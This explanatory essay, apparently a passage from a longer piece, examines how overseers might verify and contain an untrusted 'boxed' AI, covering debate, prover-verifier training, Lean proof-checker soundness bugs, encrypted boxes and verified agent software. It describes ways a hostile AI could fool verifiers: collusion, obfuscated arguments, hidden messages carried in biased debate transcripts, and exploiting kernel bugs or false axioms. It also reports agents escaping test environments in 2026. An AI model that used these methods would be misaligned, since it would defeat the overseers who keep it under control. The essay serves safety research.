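| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 0.51 | 0.78 |

In the first three rows, the verifier separated good answers from bad ones well enough to make abstaining worthwhile. In the last row, the system would have scored higher by giving every answer, because 90.7% of those it withheld were correct, well above the 75% threshold. Its high accuracy of 97.3% on the answers it gave does not account for the correct answers it withheld.

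A much simpler method, in which Sonnet answered each question eight times and the system kept only unanimous answers, reached 72% coverage and 91.5% accuracy. Both figures are higher than those for Sonnet and Haiku with a compulsory challenge, although that pair needed only about six model calls per question. The two methods catch different mistakes. On the 107 questions where unanimous voting and questioning by Haiku both kept the answer, 96.3% of the answers were correct.

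The method failed when the questions were too hard for the verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad expert-level test, Sonnet and Haiku kept 31% of their answers. Only 15.2% of those were correct, compared with 22.3% of the answers they rejected. Sedoc and colleagues explain that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept 52% of its answers on the same test, and 59% of those were correct, compared with 31% of the rest. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the kept answers would still have scored below zero.

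Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a shrinking gap between kept and rejected answers can warn users, without an answer key, that the verifier can no longer judge answers reliably. But measuring that gap requires knowing the correct answers, so overseers would not see the warning on questions that nobody has answered.

They also assume that the prover defends the answer it really considers best. They acknowledge that a prover could defeat the method by planning its arguments to get past the verifier, and so could two models working together.

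## Questions that have no formal proof

Suppose a boxed AI writes a Python program, and its overseers want to know whether the program does what they asked for in a paragraph of ordinary English. They can't use a proof checker to find out, because nobody has turned the paragraph into a formula. Most questions that overseers care about also lack a formal statement, and many are vaguer, such as whether a medical study is sound.

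One response is to replace the verifier with a neural network or a person. An untrusted AI, the prover, still makes a claim, and the weaker, trusted verifier still questions it. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) conjecture that interactive proofs will scale best to real AI systems if the verifier is a network that learns how to question the prover.

A sceptic can reply that interactive proofs get their strength from mathematics. Sum-check relies on a fact about polynomials, and no such fact applies to a paragraph of English. Hammond and Adam-Day concede much of this, writing that the theoretical results lose their strength when applied to machine learning and that nobody should take their methods, in their current form, as a guarantee of safety.

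### Training a prover and a verifier together

In 2021, Cem Anil and colleagues introduced the prover-verifier game, in which both parties are neural networks. The prover sees a question and sends one message, and the verifier then answers yes or no. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover for every yes, correct or not. The verifier therefore has to learn which messages a prover could send only if the correct answer were yes.

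Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models in 2024. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover's accuracy and the verifier's resistance to attack both rose during training. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adds that the training made solutions easier for people to check in limited time.

Anil and colleagues also studied which equilibrium such training should reach. In a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier, the verifier first commits to a way of judging, anticipating that the prover will then pick its best response. This order suits a boxed AI, since cautious overseers will assume the AI knows how the verifier works.

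Let ε_c be the highest chance that the verifier rejects a true claim from the honest prover, and ε_s the highest chance that it accepts a false claim from any prover. The pair forms a valid proof system if

ε_c + ε_s < 1

Even this seemingly weak requirement ensures that every true claim has a better chance of acceptance than any false one, and repetition can widen the gap. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of their game are exactly the valid proof systems if the verifier uses no randomness and never accepts a false claim. But such a verifier can only check ordinary certificates.

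### The flaw in the one-message game

Hammond and Adam-Day show that the result fails once the verifier may use randomness and make occasional errors. In their counterexample, the questions are the numbers 0 to 3, and the correct answer is yes for the odd ones. With one pair of strategies, the verifier always accepts the odd numbers and accepts an even number with probability at most 5/8, so the pair is a valid proof system. But it is not an equilibrium, because the prover can raise the chance of acceptance for the number 2 from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending a different message. The switch is fairly harmless, since the pair is still valid afterwards.

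A more serious problem is that an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system. The game scores the verifier on its average performance, so if one kind of question makes up most of the training data, the verifier may do best by getting those questions right, even if that makes it less accurate on all the others.

Training a verifier for average accuracy can select one that a hostile AI can exploit. Suppose verifier V judges 99% of programs perfectly but gets the remaining 1% wrong 99 times out of 100, while verifier W is wrong 5% of the time on every program. Training would select V, because it errs only about 1% of the time on average. A hostile AI would also prefer V, because it could submit faulty programs from the 1% and V would accept almost all of them.

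Hammond and Adam-Day's own protocol, which they call nip, scores both parties on the worst case:

verifier's loss = ε_c + ε_s

prover's loss = ε_c − ε_s

The prover now does best when the verifier accepts its claim, whether or not the claim is true. The two parties may also exchange many messages, so the verifier can ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of this game.

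They compare nip with several other protocols. The last column gives the class of questions each could settle with an ideal verifier and a prover with unlimited computing power.

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Reach in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-message game | One | One message, then a verdict | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | One helpful, one unhelpful | One message from either; the verifier may answer "not sure" | MA (like NP, but the verifier may use randomness) |
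| Debate | Two opponents | Many messages | PSPACE |
| nip | One | Many messages | PSPACE |
| mnip | Two on the same side who cannot talk to each other | Many messages | NEXP (like NP, but certificates may be exponentially long) |

Two more versions train the prover to reveal only the answer. They protect an honest prover's secrets from a curious verifier, but they don't stop a hostile prover from sending a message.

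The theorem about nip describes a successful outcome, but finding one is hard. Nobody can measure the worst case over all possible questions from a finite sample, and ordinary training may not reach a Stackelberg equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day discuss remedies, such as a third network that searches for difficult questions, but their experiments leave out some of the more advanced remedies.

### Tests on graphs and code

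In one experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day trained a verifier to decide whether two small graphs (networks of points and lines) are the same except for the labels on their points. They generated 10,000 graphs with about ten points each and made the verifier too weak to solve every case alone. The verifier learned to answer almost perfectly with the nip protocol but did not improve with the others.

This result is mostly due to a simple trick, in which the verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. The trick is impossible in the one-message game, where the verifier can't ask questions, and harder to learn with two provers. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore don't treat the result as a general ranking of the protocols.

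In the other experiment, which is closer to the overseers' problem, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met a description in plain English. For each task, Hammond and Adam-Day took two solutions written by people and had a language model insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. In each of eight rounds of training, both models learned from conversations in which the verifier had judged correctly.

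Every protocol was somewhat more accurate than a verifier trained alone, and nip and mnip gained the most, around 11%. To estimate the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test program ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols did much better than the lone verifier on this measure, and mnip did best.

Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the training method. The lone verifier at first accepted too few programs, and training only on its correct judgments made this worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose considerably, while the protocols' average accuracy changed little. The worst-case results are better evidence that questioning helps, since the same change improved them for every protocol.

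Both experiments train a strong model to mislead a weaker one, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such a model could learn to manipulate people too. Training a boxed AI this way would give it practice in a skill it could use against its overseers.

### What a trained verifier can promise

Learning theory does offer guarantees for trained verifiers, but they are averages. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) bounds how often one type of learned verifier will reject valid reasoning. With probability at least 1 − δ,

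expected error ≤ constant × (|H| + log(1/δ)) / m

where |H| is the number of candidate verifiers and m is the number of training examples. Ten times as many examples make the bound ten times smaller. But it applies to new problems from the same source as the examples, and a boxed AI can write arguments unlike anything in the training data.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) points out that a verifier's feedback affects the reasoning it later has to judge. A verifier that learns by imitating the recorded conversations of a perfect verifier can therefore fail in cases where one that learns through interaction succeeds.

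Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum avoid these problems in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) by training only the prover. Their "self-proving" model gives an answer and then proves it to a fixed verifier written by hand.

Suppose the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 391 and 299. The model answers 23 and adds that

4 × 299 − 3 × 391 = 23

The verifier checks that 4 × 299 − 3 × 391 = 23 and that 23 divides both 299 and 391. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 23, so no common divisor can be larger than 23. The model has to learn to find the multipliers 4 and −3 as well as the answer.

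As *How to Avoid Debate* explains, these models are sound in the usual sense but complete only on average over a range of inputs. A model that proves 95% of its answers might fail on every question of some unusual type, but it would abstain on those questions rather than give false answers. This suits a strict box, but it doesn't help with the program with an English description, because somebody must first write a sound verifier for the task.

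### A person with a limited number of questions

In *Trust but Verify*, Zhang and colleagues had one language model question another. They also put a person in the verifier's place, assuming that the AI has unlimited computing power while the person gets tired and makes mistakes. The person reviews one fixed claim as follows.

1. She decides how many rounds she can manage and what risk of accepting a false claim she will tolerate.
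2. The AI presents its case.
3. In each round, she asks for a detail and checks it. She can also ask for an explanation, which uses up a round but doesn't count as evidence.
4. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails.
5. She accepts it once enough checks have passed.
6. If she runs out of rounds, she rejects it.

Rejecting a claim by default does not show that it is false, just as a boxed AI running out of time does not. But the default gives the AI nothing to gain by dragging out the conversation until the questioner gives in.

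The main example is a conference schedule that the AI says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, for instance that no two sessions with the same speaker overlap. She then draws requirements at random and checks each against the original records. If the schedule has a conflict and the list has J requirements, each draw finds a conflict with probability at least 1/J, whatever the AI says. Questions she bases on the AI's answers have no such guarantee, so she needs to keep some random draws among them.

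The guarantees depend on three numbers:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that she carries out a check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer.

In the worst case, all her mistakes favour the AI, and a false claim passes one check with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

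If these numbers are the same in every round, a false claim survives n checks with probability at most q̄ⁿ, and a true claim from an honest AI survives with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. Each extra question lowers both bounds, making it harder for a false claim to get through but giving a true claim another chance to fail.

Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example in which a person checks the product of two 20-by-20 matrices. She can redo the whole multiplication or use a random spot check that catches a wrong product at least half the time. They assume that an honest AI answers adequately 99% of the time and that the person carries out each of five spot checks correctly about 99% of the time. She wants to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. The table includes figures calculated from their formulas.

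| Review | False product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Whole multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four spot checks | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five spot checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six spot checks | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Only the option of five spot checks meets both targets. With six, the checker also has less attention for each. But the comparison depends on guesses about human attention, since the research had no human participants. If the whole multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet both targets too.

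The conference schedule shows how badly errors can accumulate. With ten sessions there are 100 requirements. Suppose the organiser carries out 90% of checks correctly, draws a requirement at random in one round out of five, and follows the conversation in the rest. She needs 1,663 successful checks to reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%. Even if every round is a random draw, she needs 332, and the chance that she makes no mistake in 332 checks is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. With a budget of 20 rounds, she will reject every schedule, good or bad, so she would do better to check all 100 requirements once.

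Sum-check avoids this problem because a false polynomial differs from the true one at almost every point, whereas an error in an ordinary schedule or contract stays in one place.

The estimate of c has to hold even when a hostile AI gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues note that a group's average success rate does not establish this. Their guarantee also covers only one review. If the AI may revise its answer after each rejection, and each review has an independent 5% chance of accepting a false answer, the chance that at least one of 20 false answers is accepted is 64%.

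They did test deception with language models in both roles. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and told it to argue for wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, as verifier, accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), though the difference may be due to chance. These rates are low for a verifier that followed no fixed rule. But in ordinary runs Haiku accepted only two thirds of Sonnet's correct first answers, and a hostile AI could use styles of deception other than the two tested.

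### A second AI that attacks the answer

Random checks of a long contract will probably miss a single bad passage, so in debate a second AI looks for it. One AI defends the contract, the other names the passage it considers unacceptable, and a lawyer reads only that passage. If the dispute is about a long argument, the attacker picks a step and the defender breaks it into smaller steps. They repeat this until they reach a step that a person can judge.

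Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. They showed that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle every question in PSPACE. *How to Avoid Debate* reports that this result still holds when the computation consults people.

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed doubly efficient debate, in which the debaters need only a realistic amount of computing time. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the version for human judgments that vary by chance.

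1. The computation has T steps, each with the result 0 or 1. At each step, debater A states the probability that the result is 1.
2. A and its opponent B generate a random number that neither controls. This number and A's stated probability determine the result of the step.
3. B may let the step stand or dispute it.
4. If B disputes a step, the verifier samples that step many times and compares the frequency of 1s with A's figure. B wins if A was far off, and A wins if not.
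5. If B never disputes a step, the last result is the verdict.

If the claim is true, A has a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3, whatever B does. The proof assumes the computation is stable, meaning that a small change in the probabilities of the human judgments changes the probability of the final result by at most K times as much.

The number of samples in step 4 depends on K but not on T. For K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million samples. If the disputed step is a human judgment, someone would have to ask people the same question 20 million times, which is more than any group of lawyers could answer. If people always gave the same answer, one judgment would be enough.

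Debate also has requirements for the AIs, and *How to Avoid Debate* lists three: they must have a real incentive to oppose each other, they must be equally capable, and one of them must be truthful. The third depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. A dishonest debater may be able to build an "obfuscated argument", which has a flaw that is very hard to find. A 2025 variant, prover-estimator debate, lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only under another stability assumption. Neither form of debate helps if two boxed AIs both want the same false answer accepted, because the one assigned to attack the answer then has no reason to do so.

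Experiments have given debate moderate support. Hammond and Adam-Day report that Zachary Kenton and colleagues found debate better than "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. But debate had only a limited benefit over a judge working alone, perhaps because the debaters had not been trained for it. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found that training the AIs made judges more accurate in debate but not in consultancy. A single boxed AI that answers a person's questions is in the consultant's position. Zhang and colleagues report that when humans acted as consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

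### Correct verdicts that carry a message

Holland and colleagues ask what an AI can do in a debate without changing the verdict. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, using evidence chosen to make the judge also blame poor maintenance, even though the question was not about the cause.

In the doubly efficient protocol, debater A can do this by adding a small bias Δ to each probability it states if the hidden message is "yes", and subtracting Δ if it is "no". Holland and colleagues prove that the verdict hardly changes as long as Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is 150K. A's chance of winning then stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself accepts the claim. But the information that the transcript carries about the message is at least proportional to

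h × min(1, Δ²T)

where h is the reader's initial uncertainty about it, at most one bit for a yes or no.

For example, when K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, so the AI can make a fair coin land heads about 50.04% of the time for "yes" and 49.96% for "no". Nobody would notice the difference in a hundred tosses, but a reader who counts the heads in 5.76 million tosses can tell "yes" from "no" about 98% of the time.

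As a countermeasure, Holland and colleagues let B object to a persistent drift over the last W steps. A debater with a bias of at least 1/(d√W) then wins with probability at most 1/150, while an unbiased one with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch a bias of 1/(16d). But a window 100 times as long only forces the AI to make its bias ten times smaller, which it can offset with a transcript 100 times as long. The AI could also alternate the direction of its bias in a pattern the reader knows, so that the deviations cancel out within the window. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their countermeasure limits the strategy they studied but does not make the transcript confidential.

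Overseers can stop this leak by keeping the transcript in the box and releasing only the verdict, unless a person has to judge a disputed step. In that case, B's choice among a million steps can carry about 20 bits, and the person also has to read the step itself.

### From proof checker to human judge

A cleverer AI is no better at getting a false claim past a proof checker. An interactive verifier written by hand adds only a small chance of error, which repeating the check reduces.

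Repetition helps much less with a trained network. A network that misjudges a certain kind of program will tend to misjudge it every time, and a more capable AI will be better at finding such programs. The channel can still be narrow, because the network can run inside the box and send out only "accept" or "reject" at a fixed time.

A person can judge answers to questions for which nobody has a formula or training examples, but she has to read what the AI writes. If a program does the judging, the overseers can reset it after each question, whereas a person may remember the AI's arguments and they have no way to make her forget them.

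One way to limit what each person reads is to give each judge only one step of the argument. Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2020. Zhang and colleagues report that the judges caught some invalid arguments, but their assessments of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

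## Whether the checker and the box can be trusted

Every guarantee for a strict box assumes that the proof checker has no mistake the AI can exploit to send out a false answer, and that the one-bit channel is the only way out. Events in 2026 cast some doubt on both assumptions. People working with AI models found several ways to make Lean accept false proofs, and agents from more than one laboratory reached real systems from test environments.

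### Why checking is simple, and where Gödel comes in

Suppose line 12 of a formal proof is "P", line 15 is "if P then Q", and line 16 is "Q, from lines 12 and 15". A program checks line 16 by looking up the two earlier lines and comparing symbols, regardless of what P and Q mean. It goes through the proof once and stops at the end or at the first bad line.

A commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* argued that an unhackable filter is impossible in principle. Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms. The commenter concluded that every checker must encounter inputs it cannot handle, and might then hang, crash or run an attacker's code.

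The replies pointed out that this confuses checking a proof with finding one. A program that takes a statement and searches for a proof or disproof will fail on some statements. A checker takes a finished proof. If the statement has no proof, the checker rejects everything the AI submits. One reply added that Gödel's own argument relies on a program that checks proofs correctly.

The critic also argued that a program has far too many possible inputs for anyone to rule out an attack. Christiano answered that, by the same reasoning, nobody could rule out positive whole numbers with x⁵ + y⁵ = z⁵. Mathematicians have proved that there are none, since a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. When the critic objected that large companies still rely on testing because formal methods have failed on real software, another commenter replied that such software is 100 to 100,000 times as complicated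 as a proof checker.

The critic was wrong about Gödel, but even small programs can have bugs. One commenter estimated that careful programmers make one error per million lines, then revised this to one per 10,000 after seeing some evidence. At the revised rate, a 1,000-line checker has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and a 300-line checker like the one Tegmark described has about a 3% chance. Most errors would not let a false proof through, but a single one that did would be enough for the AI to exploit.

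Gödel's work limits how much anyone can prove about the axioms. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains this limit for proofs that a program is safe. (Π₁ is the logicians' label for claims that every case passes a mechanical test.) As with the number puzzle, such a proof can be trusted if the proof system is consistent, because an input that made the program unsafe would let the system prove both that the program is safe and that it is not. But by another theorem of Gödel's, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Christiano wrote that he was "OK risking the universe" on the consistency of the standard axioms of arithmetic.

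### Bugs in Lean's kernel

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaborative algebra project, explains that a Lean proof is only as trustworthy as the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. A soundness bug is a fault that lets somebody obtain a kernel-approved proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition and implies every other statement. The paper calls such bugs rare but "not entirely non-existent". In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed five of them in a month.

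The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and repeat, you always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It had no missing steps, but it exploited a fault in the Lean kernel. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False three days later, and the developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

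The table lists the five bugs, as the release notes from Lean (2026) and its later updates describe them. Nanoda is an independent program that checks Lean proofs.

| Fixed in 2026 | Fault | Found by | Independent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel did not guard against stray variables in some definitions | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not needed if the kernel runs separately from the AI's code |
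| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on some nested data types | Ramana Kumar | Nanoda did not have this bug |
| 21 August | The kernel reused saved results of equality tests wrongly | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 21 August | The kernel failed to recognise some malformed expressions | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Nanoda accepted the false proof |
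| 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted the computer's memory | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Unaffected if they did not use Lean's runtime |

The third bug was subtle. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test sometimes misses an equality but never reports a false one. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it would report that A equals C, even though it might have missed that equality without the earlier tests. Its answer therefore depended on the order of the tests. According to Lean, a crafted input could use this to create a definition whose parts disagreed, and derive False from it.

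Some of the bugs were in software the kernel relies on. The same update made Lean require a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead to incorrect results.

According to Lean, the three August bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from an untrusted source. Most mathematicians don't do this, but the overseers of a boxed AI do. The models that helped find these bugs were also probably weaker than the AI that would be boxed. Still, each bug a friendly tester finds is one the boxed AI can no longer use, and a kernel is small enough for this kind of testing to make real progress.

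An AI with a proof of False could choose freely between "proved", "disproved" and "I do not know" in the one-round protocol. Its answer would still carry only log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, but the overseers could no longer believe it. Corrupted memory could be more serious, because it sometimes lets attackers run their own code, and the AI might then control the machine that sends the report. A commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* suggests putting a "stupid hardware switch" outside the box that discards everything after the first bit.

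### Using several checkers

Another commenter there proposed using several checkers. If each of two checkers has a 50% chance of an exploitable hole, and the two have nothing in common, there is only a 25% chance that the AI can fool both. The commenter also hoped an input that exploited one checker might fail on the other. A sceptic replied that nobody could know whether the checkers' weaknesses were independent.

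The bugs of 2026 support both of them to some extent. A second checker is worth having, since nanoda would have stopped most of the attacks, but nanoda accepted one of the false proofs. According to Lean, Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit both the Lean bug of 28 July and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The developers had recently fixed the nanoda bug as well, but the example shows that an AI may be able to fool both checkers with one proof.

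Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking possibly dishonest proofs. It keeps the kernel away from any code the AI has written, which was enough to block the attack of 22 July. The developers note that some of the other bugs could still get past it unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. In a discussion on the Lean forum, Rute (2025) wrote that such tools must also confirm that the untrusted party's proof is of exactly the theorem the other party wrote. Otherwise an AI could submit a valid proof of an easier theorem.

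The tool must also reject unauthorised axioms. A false axiom can be used to prove anything, even if the kernel is perfect. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives an example. Lean can save time by running a compiled program and adding an axiom that the program's result is correct. The company found that a basic function for splitting text could violate this assumption, and used it to write a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The kernel was not at fault, but a tool that allowed only a fixed list of axioms, without the one about compiled programs, would have rejected the proof.

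Programs that sit between the prover and the kernel can fail too. *NanoProof* (2026) reports that an older version of a common interface to Lean accepted a proof that Lean itself rejected. An update removed the false acceptances but made the interface reject some valid proofs that split into branches. For a boxed AI, wrongly rejecting a proof is better than wrongly accepting one, because the overseers would get an unnecessary "I do not know" instead of a false answer. The *NanoProof* team also checked every finished proof directly in Lean.

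### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker only confirms the statement as typed, which may not be what its writer meant. Lean's handling of subtraction can cause such a mismatch, and *Maestro* (2026), which presents an AI system for writing Lean proofs, documents many others. The system disproved 22 of the statements it was supposed to prove from five collections of test problems. Most were mistranslations of correct mathematics, though one was already wrong in the source paper.

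One of them came from the Putnam, a competition for university students. The original problem concerns a function

f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …

where every coefficient is 0 or 1. If f(2/3) = 3/2, the student has to prove that f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean version contained "f 1/2", which Lean reads as f(1) divided by 2. The condition on f(2/3) forces infinitely many coefficients to be 1, so the sum for f(1) grows without limit. Lean gives such a sum the value 0, and half of 0 is rational. The typed statement is therefore false, although the competition problem is correct.

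In the one-round protocol, an honest AI would have disproved this statement, and the overseers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the original problem. The AI has no way to tell them that they misplaced a bracket. A hostile AI that noticed the mistake could decide whether to let them be misled.

Contradictory assumptions are a more dangerous error. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a theorem with a mismatched definition that made its assumptions impossible to satisfy. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the theorem had a trivial proof that established nothing about the intended problem. Overseers can guard against this by finding one example that satisfies all the assumptions. They can also ask the AI to derive a contradiction, but an answer of "I do not know" would not show that the assumptions are consistent.

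Half of *Maestro*'s 22 false statements came from a collection about verifying software, where people would want to act on the results. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list thread with Matthias Schmalz that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen unrealistic models spoil many. His experience is with people who wanted their proofs to be right, so it is weak evidence of how often a hostile prover would find a soundness bug. It does suggest overseers should put at least as much effort into checking the statement being proved as into checking the kernel.

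### Running the AI in encrypted form

A computer gives off heat and radio waves as it works, and Christiano thought it was hard to say what a superintelligent AI could do with them. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, he proposed running the AI in encrypted form so that anything the machine gives off would be meaningless.

This requires homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it cannot read. A simple version can add two numbers. Alice hides 5 by adding a secret 40, and hides 9 by adding a secret 72. A stranger who sees only 45 and 81 adds them and returns 126, without learning either original number. Alice subtracts her two secrets, 112 in total, and gets 14. A fully homomorphic scheme allows any combination of additions and multiplications, which is enough to run a whole program. Craig Gentry showed that such schemes exist if certain problems about lattices (regular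 grids of points) are too hard for any computer to solve in a realistic time.

For a boxed AI, the procedure would be as follows.

1. The overseers encrypt the AI and its data and run it without decrypting anything.
2. The AI writes its answer, which is also encrypted.
3. When the time is up, the overseers destroy the AI.
4. They run the proof checker on the encrypted answer. The verdict is a single encrypted bit.
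5. They decrypt that bit and nothing else.

The security argument works by contradiction. If the encrypted AI could affect its surroundings in a way that an encrypted harmless program could not, an observer could tell the two apart without the key, which would break the encryption. A commenter asked whether the AI could look for messages whose encrypted form happened to carry a readable signal. Christiano replied that the encryption mixes in random numbers that the AI never sees, so the AI cannot predict what its encrypted output will look like.

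The method is slow because it hides from the computer which instruction comes next and which piece of memory the program needs, so the computer may have to process all the possibilities. A commenter calculated that a program with 500 megabytes of memory might run at least 500 million times slower. Christiano's optimistic estimate for the technology of the time was a couple of billion times slower on dedicated hardware. At two billion times slower, ten minutes of the AI's computation would take about 38,000 years. He would not have been surprised if researchers eventually reduced the factor to 100, cutting the wait to less than 17 hours. These guesses date from 2010 and would need updating for current encryption and AI models.

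The encryption also leaves somebody with a key that decrypts everything. A commenter warned that a curious keyholder might decrypt a rejected answer "just to see". Others worried that she might open the box out of pity for conscious beings that the AI could be simulating, even though they had sent her no message. Christiano hoped to destroy the full key and keep a limited one that could decrypt only approved output. He admitted that this was probably impossible on ordinary computers but thought it might be possible on a quantum computer. The key can also leak through radiation from the machine that uses it.

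With an encrypted box, people therefore have to guard the key instead of the AI's computer. This may be better, since a key is much easier to guard than a large computer, but the encryption still depends on unproven assumptions about what is hard to compute. Christiano thought the encryption was less of a weak point than the test that the output must pass.

### The argument that containment is undecidable

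Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that no box can work for every AI. They call an AI containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a program that makes this prediction, and they prove that no program can predict harm correctly for every AI.

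The proof uses the halting problem in the same way as Pérez-Acle's example of the safe. A program that runs another program, T, and then does something harmful will cause harm exactly when T halts, so a perfect predictor of harm would solve the halting problem.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns a very demanding kind of containment, in which the controller has to read an arbitrary program, stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A strict box doesn't need to predict what the AI will do, because it reduces everything the AI might do to "proved", "disproved" or "I do not know", though it also blocks many harmless messages. Overseers can prepare for these three reports without knowing anything about the program that produced them. The proof of the theorem also relies on a box, because it assumes that running T cannot hurt anyone as long as T is isolated from the world.

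Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but say this does not help with a superintelligence that receives the state of the world as input and works on epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is a fair objection to using a boxed AI for such work. It does not apply to a box that only proves theorems, but such a box is much less useful. It also cannot predict what will happen when people act on a true answer, so the overseers still have to judge that themselves.

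### Proving that the software keeps the AI in

Even if an AI is unpredictable, engineers can try to prove properties of the software around it. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) do this for PocketFlow, a small program that turns an AI model's replies into actions such as reading a file. They treat the AI as a procedure that may return any action, and prove that the software obeys its rules in every case. The proof does not depend on the AI's intelligence or motives, so the guarantee does not weaken as models improve.

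The proof has two parts. The first shows that a simplified model of the software never breaks the rules, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses. The second shows that every step of the detailed model corresponds to a permitted step of the simplified one. A proof checker for the language Dafny confirmed both parts and then translated the verified program into Python.

PocketFlow's modest rules let the AI read files only in one folder, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. PocketFlow has just four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney point out that the guarantee would be worth little if one of them were "run any command". A box with three possible reports has a much narrower interface, so it should be a good candidate for this method. Its rule might require the software to send exactly one report per round, and to send "proved" only if the checker has accepted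 a proof.

The guarantee assumes that the AI can affect the world only through the verified software. The proof does not cover timing, signals such as radio waves, or faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney mention one such fault, a recently disclosed hole in Linux that had gone unnoticed for almost a decade and let users gain privileges they should not have had. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* notes more generally that a safety proof is about a mathematical model of a program's execution, and the machine may not behave like the model.

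A safety rule can also be trivially true because it applies to nothing, like a theorem with contradictory assumptions. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal specifications and ran three automatic tests to catch bad ones. In one experiment, the template they supplied did not fit the software, and a model that could see the code left the relevant entry blank. The resulting safety rule applied to nothing, but the specification passed all three tests and the Dafny verifier accepted the proof.

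### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating in a supposedly isolated test environment attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

These incidents are strong evidence that capable developers can be wrong about whether an AI is isolated. Anthropic's cases went back to April, so such a mistake can go unnoticed for months. Both the one-round protocol and Moon and Varshney's theorem rely on the assumption that everything passes through one channel, and that assumption failed in ordinary practice.

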